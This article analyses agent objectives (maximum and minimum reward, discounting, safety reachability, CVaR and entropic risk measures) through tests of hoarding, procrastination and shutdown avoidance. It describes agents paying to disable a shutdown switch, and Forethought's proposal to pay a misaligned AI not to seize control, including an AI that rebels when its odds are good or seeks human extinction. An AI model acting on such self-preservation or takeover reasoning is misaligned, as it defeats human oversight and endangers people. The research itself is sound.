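Dividing a stock of resources between several steps lowers the largest reward, so an agent that maximizes its largest reward does best to spend everything at once. In the eleven-step hoarding test, it waits until the last step and spends about 171 units. A summing agent does the same, but only because the stock grows and each unit spent brings the same reward. If the reward is the logarithm of spending, the summing agent spreads its spending out, while the first agent still spends everything at the end.

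Without a deadline, no plan is optimal, just as with the undiscounted sum, and an agent that always waits for a higher peak hoards forever. Koopmans called a similar problem in undiscounted saving the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", as Rendall notes in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*. In *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, Shiell (2005) proposes excluding plans in which consumption ever falls. This would rule out a single large splurge, but it wouldn't make the agent start spending, since the level of consumption it could sustain also rises the longer it waits.

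Discounting the maximum can restore an agent's incentive to reach a goal quickly. With γ = 1, an agent that is sure to reach the goal has no reason to get there today rather than in a thousand steps, but with any lower γ it does. In the project test, only one reward differs from 0, so the discounted maximum and the discounted sum lead to the same choice of when to hand in the project.

They also share the threshold in the hoarding test, where the agent spends everything immediately if γ is below about 0.952 and keeps waiting if γ is above it. With logarithmic rewards and γ = 0.99, it waits until step 5 and then spends its whole stock of about 128 units. It has nothing left to spend after that, so its reward at each later step is the logarithm of 0, or minus infinity, but the maximum ignores those steps. A summing agent with the same γ spends 1% of its stock at each step and never runs out.

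Discounting also limits how long the agent has a reason to keep running. To beat a record of 1 set now, a reward t steps later has to exceed 1/γᵗ. If rewards cannot exceed 5 and γ is 0.99, no reward can beat the record after 160 steps, and from then on the agent is indifferent to shutdown.

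## The minimum over time

Suppose a job gives a reward of −1 at the first step and 10 at every later step, while idling gives 0 forever. An agent that sums its rewards takes the job if it has at least two steps left. An agent that maximises its smallest reward never takes it, because the smallest reward from the job is −1 and the smallest from idling is 0. It would still idle if each later reward were a billion instead of 10. In the three-state example with a goal worth 1,000, this agent would never leave the common state, because the only way to the goal passes through a reward of −1. This isn't procrastination by the definition used here, because the agent never ranks the job above idling.

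Economists have studied this rule as a principle of fairness between generations, and control engineers as a way to keep machines out of danger. Some researchers also use it to train language models.

### The generation that has to save

Economists call the rule maximin. It ranks histories by the standard of living of their worst-off generation. People often credit it to the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted societies to judge their institutions by how the worst-off members fare, and the economist Robert Solow applied it to saving in 1974. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, describe part of its appeal. In an economy that depends on machinery and an exhaustible resource, maximin forbids a planner from letting consumption dwindle towards zero when it could stay constant forever. A planner who maximises a discounted sum would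 let it dwindle, however low the discount rate.

But maximizing the minimum also rules out investment. Saving makes the present generation poorer and later ones richer. If the present generation is already the worst off, its loss lowers the score and the later gains don't count. The best saving rate under this rule is therefore zero unless the population grows or technology improves, as HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains. A poor society stays poor for the same reason that the agent refuses the job. Rawls objected that unmodified maximin would mean "either no saving at all or not enough saving to improve social circumstances".

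Rawls suggested treating the people who choose the principle as representatives of family lines who care about their descendants. One way to formalise this is to score each generation by the discounted sum of its own and all later utilities, and maximise the lowest score. A generation can now gain from saving. But the plan may be inconsistent, because a generation that was distant when the plan began gives more weight to its own near future. Guillermo Calvo showed in 1978 that a consistent solution exists in a standard growth model.

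Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long propose a mixture instead:

(1 − θ) × (discounted sum of utilities) + θ × (lowest utility of any generation),

where θ is between 0 and 1. Applied to the job at γ = 0.9, the sum is −1 + 90 = 89 and the minimum is −1, so the agent takes the job unless θ is above about 0.989. Even a small weight on the sum is enough here, because the gain is so much larger than the cost.

In the simulated economy, people harvest a renewable resource and also value the remaining stock, and the score weights consumption and the stock equally. The stock starts at half the level that a discounted-sum planner would eventually reach. The percentages below compare the first generation's consumption with that planner's eventual consumption.

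| Criterion | First generation's consumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Just under 60% | The stock and consumption never change |
| Discounted sum | 43% | Both rise steadily |
| Mixture | About 50% | The standard of living stays level for about 18 generations, then rises |

Maximin is the kindest of the three to the first generation and the only one that leaves its descendants no better off.

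An earlier mixture, by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, combined the discounted sum with the level that utility approaches in the long run. Many growth models have no optimal plan under this criterion. The long-run term is highest if the economy eventually moves to the best permanent stock, no matter when, while the discounted sum is higher the later the move happens. Any plan that makes the move is therefore worse than one that makes it later. Replacing the long-run level with the minimum removes this problem in the models that Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long examine.

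### Keeping a safe distance

Control engineers use the minimum to find out whether a machine can stay out of trouble indefinitely. They give each state s a safety margin h(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative if the machine has failed. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it starts in s and acts as well as possible from then on. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, gives the standard recursion for a system without chance:

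V(s) = min(h(s), max over actions of V(s′)),

where s′ is the next state. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable. A car that is 30 metres from a wall and needs 40 metres to stop has a comfortable margin but a negative value. This approach is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. Solving the recursion on a grid of states becomes impractical beyond about five continuous variables, according to Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*.

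Reinforcement learning can handle larger problems, but the recursion doesn't suit it. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that the recursion has false solutions. Suppose the margin h(s) is never below −10, but a learning algorithm starts with an estimate of −100 for every state. The smaller of h(s) and −100 is always −100, so the estimate already satisfies the recursion and never improves.

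Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min(h(s), max over actions of V(s′)).

One can read γ as the chance that the run continues. If the run stops, only the present margin counts. At γ = 0.9, the false estimate of −100 rises to about −90 after one update, and each further update removes at least a tenth of the remaining error. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned safe sets against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

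The method is still in use. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a version in which an opponent chooses the most harmful disturbance. In *λ-Reachability* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues predict falls and collisions for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They note that Fisac's method needs γ below 1 to learn stably but close to 1 to be accurate. Their alternative takes the worst danger over a random number of steps and controls stability with a separate parameter. It classified safe states and estimated margins more accurately than the one-step method.

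A value of this kind measures only safety. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot can usually stay safe by never moving, like the agent at the start of this section that idles forever. They combine safety with a goal by scoring each moment as the smaller of two numbers: how well the robot meets its goal at that moment, and its worst safety margin so far. The run's score is the highest score of any moment. A robot that never moves now scores badly unless it started at the goal. However, a crash after the highest-scoring moment doesn't lower the run's score, so the designer has to decide what happens once the robot reaches the goal.

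### Steady rewards and shared bad luck

On the gambling test, an agent that maximises its expected minimum takes the steady plan, because its worst step is 4 and the risky plan always contains a 0. If the worst reward so far is y and the next is x, the new minimum is min(y, x), which rises with x until x reaches y and then stays at y. Adding an independent fair bet to x therefore can't raise the expected minimum, and lowers it if the bet could leave x either above or below y.

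When bets depend on each other, however, maximising the minimum can lead an agent to gamble. Suppose one step gives 10 or 0 with equal probability and another gives a certain 5. The minimum is 5 or 0, with an average of 2.5. Now replace the certain 5 with a bet that gives 10 when the other step does and 0 otherwise. The minimum is then 10 or 0, with an average of 5. The expected total is 10 in both cases, so the agent gambles by the definition used here. Once a run contains a 0, further zeros don't lower the minimum, so the agent does best to concentrate its low rewards in the same runs. An agent that maximises its largest reward does best to spread its high rewards across different runs.

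The same flatness lets past harm change an agent's incentives. After a reward of −10, no later reward of −10 or higher affects the score. A robot that has crashed once therefore has no reason to avoid another crash of the same severity, or to prefer a good day to a mediocre one. The reachability recursion avoids this problem by scoring only the present and future. Ignoring the past is harmless when there is no chance involved, or against a worst-case opponent, because a plan that maximizes the future minimum also maximizes the minimum with the past included.

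When an agent maximizes the expected minimum reward, ignoring past rewards can lead to a wrong choice. Suppose the agent's worst reward so far is 3, and at its last step it can take a certain 5 or a coin toss that gives 12 or 2. The coin toss averages 7, so an agent that considers only future rewards takes it. But the expected minimum over the whole run is 2.5 with the coin toss and 3 with the certain 5. The agent therefore has to remember its worst reward so far, just as it has to remember its best when maximizing the expected maximum.

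In the project test, if the list continues after the agent hands in the project, every plan has a minimum of 0, so the agent has no reason ever to finish. If handing in the project ends the list, the agent hands it in at step 1 and gets 1/2, because waiting even one step would add a 0 to the list.

### Living off the interest

In the hoarding test, the agent spends only the growth of its stock, 5 of its 105 units, at every step forever. Spending more at every step would eventually exhaust the stock, and spending less at any step would lower the minimum. The plan stays the same if the reward is the logarithm of spending, because only the order of the rewards matters when nothing is random.

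The agent eventually turns every original unit into reward, although it looks like it is hoarding because it always has 100 units left after spending. The 5 units it spends at the second step come from about 4.76 of the original units and their growth, the next 5 come from about 4.54, and so on. Together with the 5 units spent at the first step, these amounts add up to the original 105. With a deadline after eleven steps, the agent spends about 12 units at each step and has none left at the end.

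Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to hold a larger stock. Suppose it will lose 42 units at some unknown time after its first step. If it spends 5 per step until then, the loss leaves 63 units, enough to sustain only 3 per step. If it spends 4 per step, its stock grows, and after 15 steps it can take the loss and still spend 4 per step. Even if the loss comes sooner, its minimum spending per step stays above 3.

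If the loss is possible but not certain, a reserve may still be worth having. But once the danger passes without a loss, the agent's minimum is already 4, and spending the surplus can't raise it. The agent gets the same score whether it spends the surplus or keeps it forever, so it may hoard.

### Stopping while nothing has gone wrong

If shutdown ends the list of rewards, running longer can lower the minimum but never raise it. The agent therefore has no reason to resist shutdown, and it prefers to stop if a later reward might fall below the lowest so far. In the shutdown test, leaving the switch alone gives a minimum of 1 and disabling it gives 1 − c, so the agent won't give up any reward to keep running.

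An agent that maximizes its minimum reward may accept a large loss to be shut down. Suppose it has received only rewards of 1 and expects a reward of −10 later if it continues. It would accept a reward of −9 now in exchange for being shut down. Tang and colleagues define the minimum of an empty list as infinity, so an agent that uses this convention and can shut itself down would prefer to do so before receiving any reward.

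Adding zeros after shutdown reverses the preference of an agent whose rewards are all positive. Leaving the switch alone then gives a minimum of 0, while disabling it gives 1 − c, so the agent will give up any c below 1 to disable it. This limit stays at 1 even if each later step is worth 1,000, because a larger c would make the present reward, and so the minimum, negative. With the same rewards, a summing agent with γ = 0.99 would give up as much as 99,000 to disable the switch.

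The resistance disappears if the agent has already received a negative reward, because the zeros can no longer lower its minimum. It also disappears if shutdown is certain eventually, because the minimum will be 0 or lower whenever shutdown happens, so the agent gains nothing by delaying it. If the agent expects negative rewards, it prefers the zeros and seeks shutdown.

### Discounting the worst step

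The discounted minimum is the smallest of r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃ and so on. At γ = 0.9, a disaster of −10 ten steps away counts as −10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about −3.5. The agent would choose that disaster over a reward of −4 now, and gains by postponing any harm it can't avoid.

Discounting makes positive rewards smaller, and so more likely to be the minimum. A reward of 1 at each of ten steps scores 0.39, while a single reward of 1 scores 1. If shutdown ends the list of rewards, the agent would give up as much as 0.61 of its first reward to shut down after one step instead of receiving nine more rewards of 1. An endless run of rewards scores 0 whether each reward is 1 or 1,000.

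To correct this problem, Akametalu and colleagues subtract an upper limit L from every reward so that none is positive, take the discounted minimum, and add L back. The table compares the methods at γ = 0.9, with L = 10.

| Method | 1 for three steps | 1 forever | 1 for ten steps, then −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted minimum | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Discounted minimum | 0.81 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Akametalu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
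| Fisac and colleagues | 1 | 1 | −2.8 |

The corrected score no longer penalizes long runs, but here it does not reflect the disaster, because the −10 counts as about 3 after the correction, which is higher than the 1 at the first step. Akametalu and colleagues offer a cautious threshold to compensate. If the worst moment always comes within ten steps, one can treat every score up to about 6.5 as possibly unsafe. This catches every disaster but also flags the harmless endless run of 1s.

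Fisac's recursion detects this disaster but can miss a later one. If the −10 comes after 23 steps of 1 instead of ten, the starting state has a slightly positive value and looks safe. At γ = 0.99, this takes 239 steps. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, also criticise the recursion for inserting the discount without deriving it from a score for whole runs. Interpreting γ as the probability of continuing after each step doesn't fully answer this criticism. For margins of 2, 5 and −1, the recursion gives −0.16 at γ = 0.9, but the expected minimum of a run that stops with probability 0.1 after each step is −0.43. The values differ because the recursion averages over later stopping times before comparing the result with the present margin.

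Solanki and colleagues replace the minimum with a discounted sum. Their reward is 0 outside the unsafe region and negative inside it, so the sum is negative exactly when the machine enters the region. But every safe run scores 0, however narrowly it avoided an accident.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) return to the plain discounted minimum in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so a disaster's score stays negative however late it comes. They prove that the discounted recursion for this score has a single solution and that repeated updates converge to it. This seems the best of the discounted versions for deciding whether a machine can stay safe, but it is a poor way to choose between safe plans because it still scores short runs higher than long ones.

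Discounting the future also makes an agent that maximises the minimum favour later times over earlier ones. HET Website describes a father who maximises the minimum of his own utility and his descendants' discounted utilities. Because he underrates their utility, he gives them more to compensate, and with infinitely many descendants he keeps nothing for himself, which HET Website calls "infinite patience".

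The hoarding test shows the same effect. With eleven steps and γ = 0.9, the agent spends about 7 units at the first step and 20 at the last, instead of 12 at each. With a hundred steps, it spends about 0.02 units at the first step. With no deadline, it can't keep the score above 0, so every plan ties. If γ is 0.99 instead, it can keep the score above 0 with no deadline by spending about 4 units at the first step and 1% more at each step after that. A summing agent with γ = 0.9 would have spent all 105 units immediately.

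## Risk measures of the total

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent's two rewards are 12 then 0, or 0 then 12. The total is 12 either way, so an agent that sums its rewards faces no risk, while an agent that maximises its smallest reward values the plan at 0. When the total does depend on chance, a summing agent can still be cautious if it scores the possible totals with a risk measure that gives extra weight to low ones.

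One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share α of the possible totals. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible total. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) uses CVaR to model how people plan.

The entropic measure of a random total Z is −(1/a) · ln E[e^(−aZ)], where a is the degree of risk aversion. Low totals dominate the average because e^(−aZ) grows quickly as Z falls. As a approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean, and a negative value of a describes a risk-seeking agent. A third approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

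The table compares a sure total of 12 with two bets at even odds.

| Score | Sure 12 | 26 or 0 | 22 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Mean of the worst half | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the best half | 12 | 26 | 22 |
| Entropic, a = 0.1 | 12 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | 12 | 11.3 | 9.8 |

An agent that maximises the mean takes the first bet and refuses the second. The three cautious agents refuse both. An agent that maximises the mean of its best half takes both, even though the second averages less than 12. Even this agent would refuse the risky plan in the original gambling test, because the best half of 9 or 0 is only 9.

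The size of the rewards affects some of these choices. If every reward is a tenth as large, the entropic agent values the bet that pays 2.6 or 0 at about 1.22, so it now prefers the bet to a sure 1.2. A CVaR agent's choices stay the same. Subtracting the variance can also produce absurd choices. With a variance weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the first bet scores −3.9, so the agent prefers a sure 0, even though the bet never pays less than 0.

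### Shortfall below a threshold

CVaR has a second form that shows how an agent behaves partway through a run:

CVaR = max over k of (k − E[(k − Z)⁺]/α).

Here k is a threshold and (k − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the total Z falls below k, or 0 if it doesn't.

This follows from splitting the possible totals into the worst share α and the rest. The shortfall (k − Z)⁺ is at least k − Z in the worst share, where k − Z averages k − CVaR, and at least 0 in the rest. The expected shortfall is therefore at least α(k − CVaR), which rearranges to CVaR ≥ k − E[(k − Z)⁺]/α for any threshold k. The two sides are equal when k lies on the boundary between the worst share and the rest, because then no total in the worst share is above k and no other total is below it. For the worst three quarters of the bet on 26 or 0, that boundary is 26, and the formula gives 26 − 13/0.75, or about 8.7.

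Maximising CVaR means finding the best threshold and minimising the expected shortfall below it. Suppose the threshold is 20 and the agent's last choice is whether to toss a coin that wins 6 or loses 5.

- With a total of 30 so far, it ends above 20 either way, so it is indifferent. It would also be indifferent to throwing away 10 units.
- With a total of 20, the toss brings an expected shortfall of 2.5 and refusing brings none, so it refuses.
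- With a total of 5, the toss leaves a shortfall of 9 or 20, which averages 14.5. Refusing leaves 15, so it tosses the coin, as a risk-neutral agent would.

The agent is cautious only near the threshold. It has to remember its total so far, just as an agent that maximises its largest or smallest reward has to remember something about its past. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott proposed adding this total to the state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade point out in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the resulting algorithms require much more computation.

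### A plan the agent later abandons

An agent that ignores its past and applies the same α at every step can be inconsistent, much like one with present bias. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an action leads to a total of 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent faces a second choice, between a sure 0 and a bet that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

Let α be 0.1. Before the first step, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the runs in which the agent faces the second choice. The bet averages 0.7 across those runs, so the agent plans to take it. When the agent reaches the second choice, it considers the worst tenth of the outcomes that are still possible. The bet yields −2 there, so the agent takes the sure 0 instead.

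The agent could keep to its plan by changing α. Once it reaches the second choice, everything that can still happen belongs to the original worst tenth, so α should rise to 1, which makes the agent risk-neutral. Good luck lowers α. Suppose α is 0.3 and each step has a 5% chance of disaster. After one safe step, the rest of the worst 30% makes up 25 of the remaining 95 percentage points, so α falls to about 0.26. After another safe step, it falls to 0.22. In a second paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent that adjusts α this way as it walks past a lava pit. It took a risky route at first and kept further from the pit near the end.

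In 2015, Chow and colleagues built a planning method in which the agent tracks its current α instead of its total. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that this method can choose a suboptimal policy, however finely it divides the possible risk levels. The method can fail because the right adjustment to α depends on the agent's whole plan. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a case in which agents that start at levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with level 0.5, and each needs a different action there.

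### Caution at every step

A nested risk measure avoids the inconsistency. The agent works backwards, scoring the last step with CVaR, adding that score to the reward before it, and applying CVaR again, until it reaches the first step. In the example, the agent values the second choice at 0, plans to take the sure 0, and does so.

Consistency here means that if two plans have the same reward now, and one is at least as good from the next step on no matter what happens, then that plan must also be judged at least as good now. Andrzej Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that every consistent risk measure has the nested form under some standard conditions, as *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) recounts. Researchers still build on the result, for example in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026).

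But consistency doesn't determine how cautious to be. According to *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026), for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, one can construct nested measures that make it consistent.

The drawback is that caution compounds with each step. Suppose each step gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Over ten steps the total averages 8, and the worst tenth of totals averages about 4.3. Under nested CVaR at α = 0.1, the last step is worth −1 and each earlier step adds another −1, so the ten steps are worth −10 at the start. This is the worst possible total, which has a probability of one in ten billion. An agent that could stop immediately with 0 would do so. If the designer treated all ten steps as one, the same agent would value them at about 4.3 and continue, so its caution depends on how finely the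 designer divides time. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

When each step carries a constant risk of ending the run, nested CVaR acts like a lower discount factor. If the agent survives each step with probability γ and its rewards are positive, it behaves as if that probability were

γ′ = 1 − (1 − γ)/α,

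provided α is larger than 1 − γ. A 5% risk fills half of the worst tenth, so at α = 0.1 the agent treats it as a 50% risk. Its effective horizon shrinks from 20 steps to 2.

### Which measures allow exact planning

Dynamic programming finds a best policy by working backwards, choosing the best action in each state without regard to how the agent got there. Marthe and colleagues asked which scores of an undiscounted total this method can maximise exactly over a finite horizon. They showed that any such score must meet two conditions. Adding the same amount to two options must not reverse their ranking, because the agent may arrive with any total. Mixing both options with the same third possibility must not reverse it either, because the agent may never reach the state where it chooses between them.

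CVaR satisfies the first condition but not the second. At α = 0.1, a sure 0 beats the bet on 1 or −2, but mixing each with a 90% chance of 2 reverses the order. Subtracting the variance can fail in the same way. The logarithm of the total satisfies the second condition but not the first, since a rich agent accepts bets that a poor one refuses. Marthe and colleagues proved that, among continuous measures, only the mean and the entropic measure satisfy both, up to rescalings that leave every ranking unchanged. This holds even for an algorithm that tracks the full distribution of returns, which can approximate a given policy's CVaR but can't guarantee finding the policy with the best CVaR.

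The entropic measure is therefore consistent without the compounding that nested CVaR produces, because applying it at every step gives the same answer as applying it once to the total. Discounting breaks this agreement by giving later rewards less weight. The same aversion to risk in the discounted total then means less aversion to risk in those rewards, so the agent has to adjust its risk aversion a at every step, and its best action depends on the time as well as the state.

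### Learning only from the worst runs

An agent may also fail to learn the policy that its risk measure favours. A common way to train for CVaR is to sample a batch of runs, keep the worst fraction α and adjust the policy to improve those. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) found that this can cause "blindness to success".

In one maze task, reaching the goal adds 16 to the return, and each step subtracts 1, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone with a 20% chance of a guard, who takes away 32 on average. The short route has the best average return, and the long route has the best CVaR. But early in training, most runs reach neither the goal nor the guard and get the same low return. The algorithm learns only from the worst 5% of runs, and these are all alike, so it has nothing to learn from them. It discards any run that reaches the goal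 by the long route, because that run's return is too high to be in the worst 5%.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that an agent can be extremely unlikely to escape this trap. If a quarter of runs share the lowest return, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 runs, its chance of escaping within a million training steps is less than one in ten million. To avoid the trap, they start with α = 1, so that the agent learns from all its runs, then gradually lower α while sampling dangerous conditions more often. An agent trained this way learned the long route. In a driving simulation, the agent trained with their method kept a safe distance from the car ahead, whereas the standard CVaR agent kept too far back and the risk-neutral agent had an accident.

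### When caution favours survival

All of these measures equal the total when outcomes are certain, so the tests for procrastination, shutdown avoidance and hoarding give the same results as they do for a sum. If chance is involved, the effect of risk aversion on shutdown depends on which option has the uncertain outcome.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left, each worth 1, and the switch has a 10% chance of stopping it after the current step. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its total is 10 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. If it disables the switch, its total is 10 − c for certain.

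| Score | Largest c the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 |
| Entropic, a = 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Mean of the worst half | 1.8 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 9 |

Here caution makes the agent give up as much as ten times more reward to avoid shutdown. Now suppose the switch is certain to work unless the agent disables it. An attempt to disable it succeeds half the time, for a total of 10, and otherwise leaves a total of 0. Accepting shutdown gives a total of 1. An agent that maximises the mean makes the attempt, which is worth 5 on average. An agent that maximises its worst-half mean accepts shutdown, because the attempt's worst-half mean is 0. An entropic agent with a = 0.1 values the attempt at 3.8 and still makes it, so a little risk aversion isn't enough to make the agent accept shutdown.

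Risk aversion can also discourage hoarding. Suppose the stock grows by 5% per step but has a 4% chance of vanishing. Waiting one step multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.96, or 1.008, on average, so a summing agent keeps waiting. A nested agent that considers only the worst half of outcomes treats the chance of loss as 8%. By that measure, waiting multiplies the stock by 1.05 × 0.92, or 0.966, so the agent spends it all immediately.

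### Paying AI agents not to rebel

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes using risk aversion as a safety measure. It considers an AI with goals its developers didn't intend and a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral about resources, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe, but if it is risk-averse enough, it would cooperate in return for a small amount of resources.

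The proposal uses the same mathematics as the entropic measure, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion, but applies it to the AI's resources instead of its reward. The AI's wealth is what it owns plus the discounted value of its future payments, and its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. Utility can't exceed 1, so a 50% chance of the universe has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, the promise has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this is equivalent to payments of roughly 10 cents a day.

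Constant aversion suits this purpose for the same reason that it suits dynamic programming. The AI's wealth and unrelated risks don't affect its choices, so a trainer can reward the right choice without knowing what else the AI owns or expects. If the AI refuses one bet, it also refuses any number of independent copies. A CVaR agent can refuse one bet but accept a bundle of them. At α = 0.1, it values one of the bets on 1 or −1 at −1 and a bundle of ten at 4.3.

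Greater risk aversion doesn't always make an AI safer. A very risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than wait for a 51% chance of $394. But a wide range of risk aversion levels would work. With an aversion 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a very capable AI.

The proposal's clearest limit is that it works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI that is certain of receiving $800 would still rebel if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. It might also cooperate until its chances were that good, and then rebel. Forethought accepts that the proposal wouldn't restrain an extremely powerful AI, and hopes that developers could first pay weaker ones to reveal their goals and help with safety research.

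Risk aversion about resources may also imply risk aversion about whatever the AI uses them for. Forethought describes an AI that cares only about human welfare and is so afraid of a hellish future that it tries to drive humanity extinct to rule one out. It argues that companies shouldn't combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints. The AI could also save its payments and gradually gain power. Forethought replies that an AI this cautious would rarely make the risky investments needed to grow rich. That makes the AI less likely to accumulate resources quickly, but it doesn't give it a reason to spend what it has.

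Nobody can safely test whether risk aversion learned from small bets would survive a real opportunity to take over the world, and the available experiments are much more modest. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can align language models' choices with chosen utility functions, including those with constant absolute risk aversion. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model on CVaR with an adjustable α, and lower values of α should make its answers more conservative.

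In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested Forethought's target more directly. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal, also worked on the study. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if the description were always in their instructions. The target is a constant risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar, at which a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth about $38. One test question gives the model $70,000 and a choice of two bets. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and the second a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Losing either bet costs the model everything. The second bet has a far higher average payoff, but the target answer is the first because, at these stakes, the choice depends almost entirely on the chance of losing everything.

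In the original question format, training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models. When the format changed, the best-trained version of each Qwen model chose correctly in at least 90% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original questions. On Gemma, the directly trained versions did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference.

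Without such training, recent models mostly lean toward caution. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and looked for the sure amount each considered equally good. That amount was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The researchers caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

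The training also increased the preference for short-term reward in all four of Dhoot and colleagues' models, the largest consistent side effect they found. If that preference carried over to an agent's actions, the agent would give up less to avoid a distant shutdown, but it would also care less about distant harm.

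## Gambling caused by budgets and deadlines

Some agents gamble because their objective favours risk, and others because only their largest reward counts. An agent that maximises the plain expected sum of its rewards can also gamble if its run can end before its losses count in full. With more time left, the same agent may turn down good bets to make sure it keeps running.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, describe an agent whose budget grows with every positive reward and shrinks with every loss. The run ends when the budget reaches zero. The budget can't go below zero, so an agent with 10 left that takes a loss of 100 gives up only 10. With a budget of b, a reward of R therefore counts as max(−b, R), the clipped reward. Economists call this protection limited liability. A company's owners can lose what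 they put in but don't have to pay the rest of its debts.

The model generalises one from *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022), in which a player repeatedly chooses between random sources of reward and has to stop when the money runs out.

### A risky answer in the last round

The value of having a budget b is the sum of two terms:

v(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + E[v′(b′)].

Here b′ is the budget after this round, and v′ is the value of that budget with one fewer round left, which is 0 if b′ is 0. The first term encourages risk because clipping reduces the worst losses without reducing the gains, while the second discourages it because the agent earns nothing more once the run ends.

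In the paper's main example, an AI assistant helps a user who will leave if their accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The table shows the value of each response when only one round is left. The last column is an addition to the paper's example.

| Answer | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Clipped, budget 10 | Clipped, budget 60 |
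|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Extreme | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 6.5 |

With a budget of 10, both bad outcomes count as −10. The extreme answer is less likely to turn out badly, so the assistant chooses it. The extreme answer remains the best choice in this last round until the budget reaches 50.

The assistant is gambling if losses are counted in full, because it chooses a riskier option with a lower expected reward. But that option has the highest expected total under the clipped rewards.

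### How time left changes the choice

Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved how the agent behaves at the extremes of budget and remaining time. With a small enough budget and little time left, the agent considers only the possible gains, weighted by their probabilities, and ignores the size of the losses. With a small budget and a long horizon, it chooses the action most likely to keep it running, provided that action is safer by a sufficient margin. With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A budget that covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round is always large enough, because clipping never takes effect.

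Another of their examples is small enough to work out completely. The agent starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a golden coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The table gives the average amount the agent ends with if it plays as well as possible after its first choice.

| Rounds | Golden coin first | Silver coin first |
|---|---|---|
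| 1 | $5.50 | $2 |
| 3 | $6.88 | $6.50 |
| 10 | $10 | $11 |

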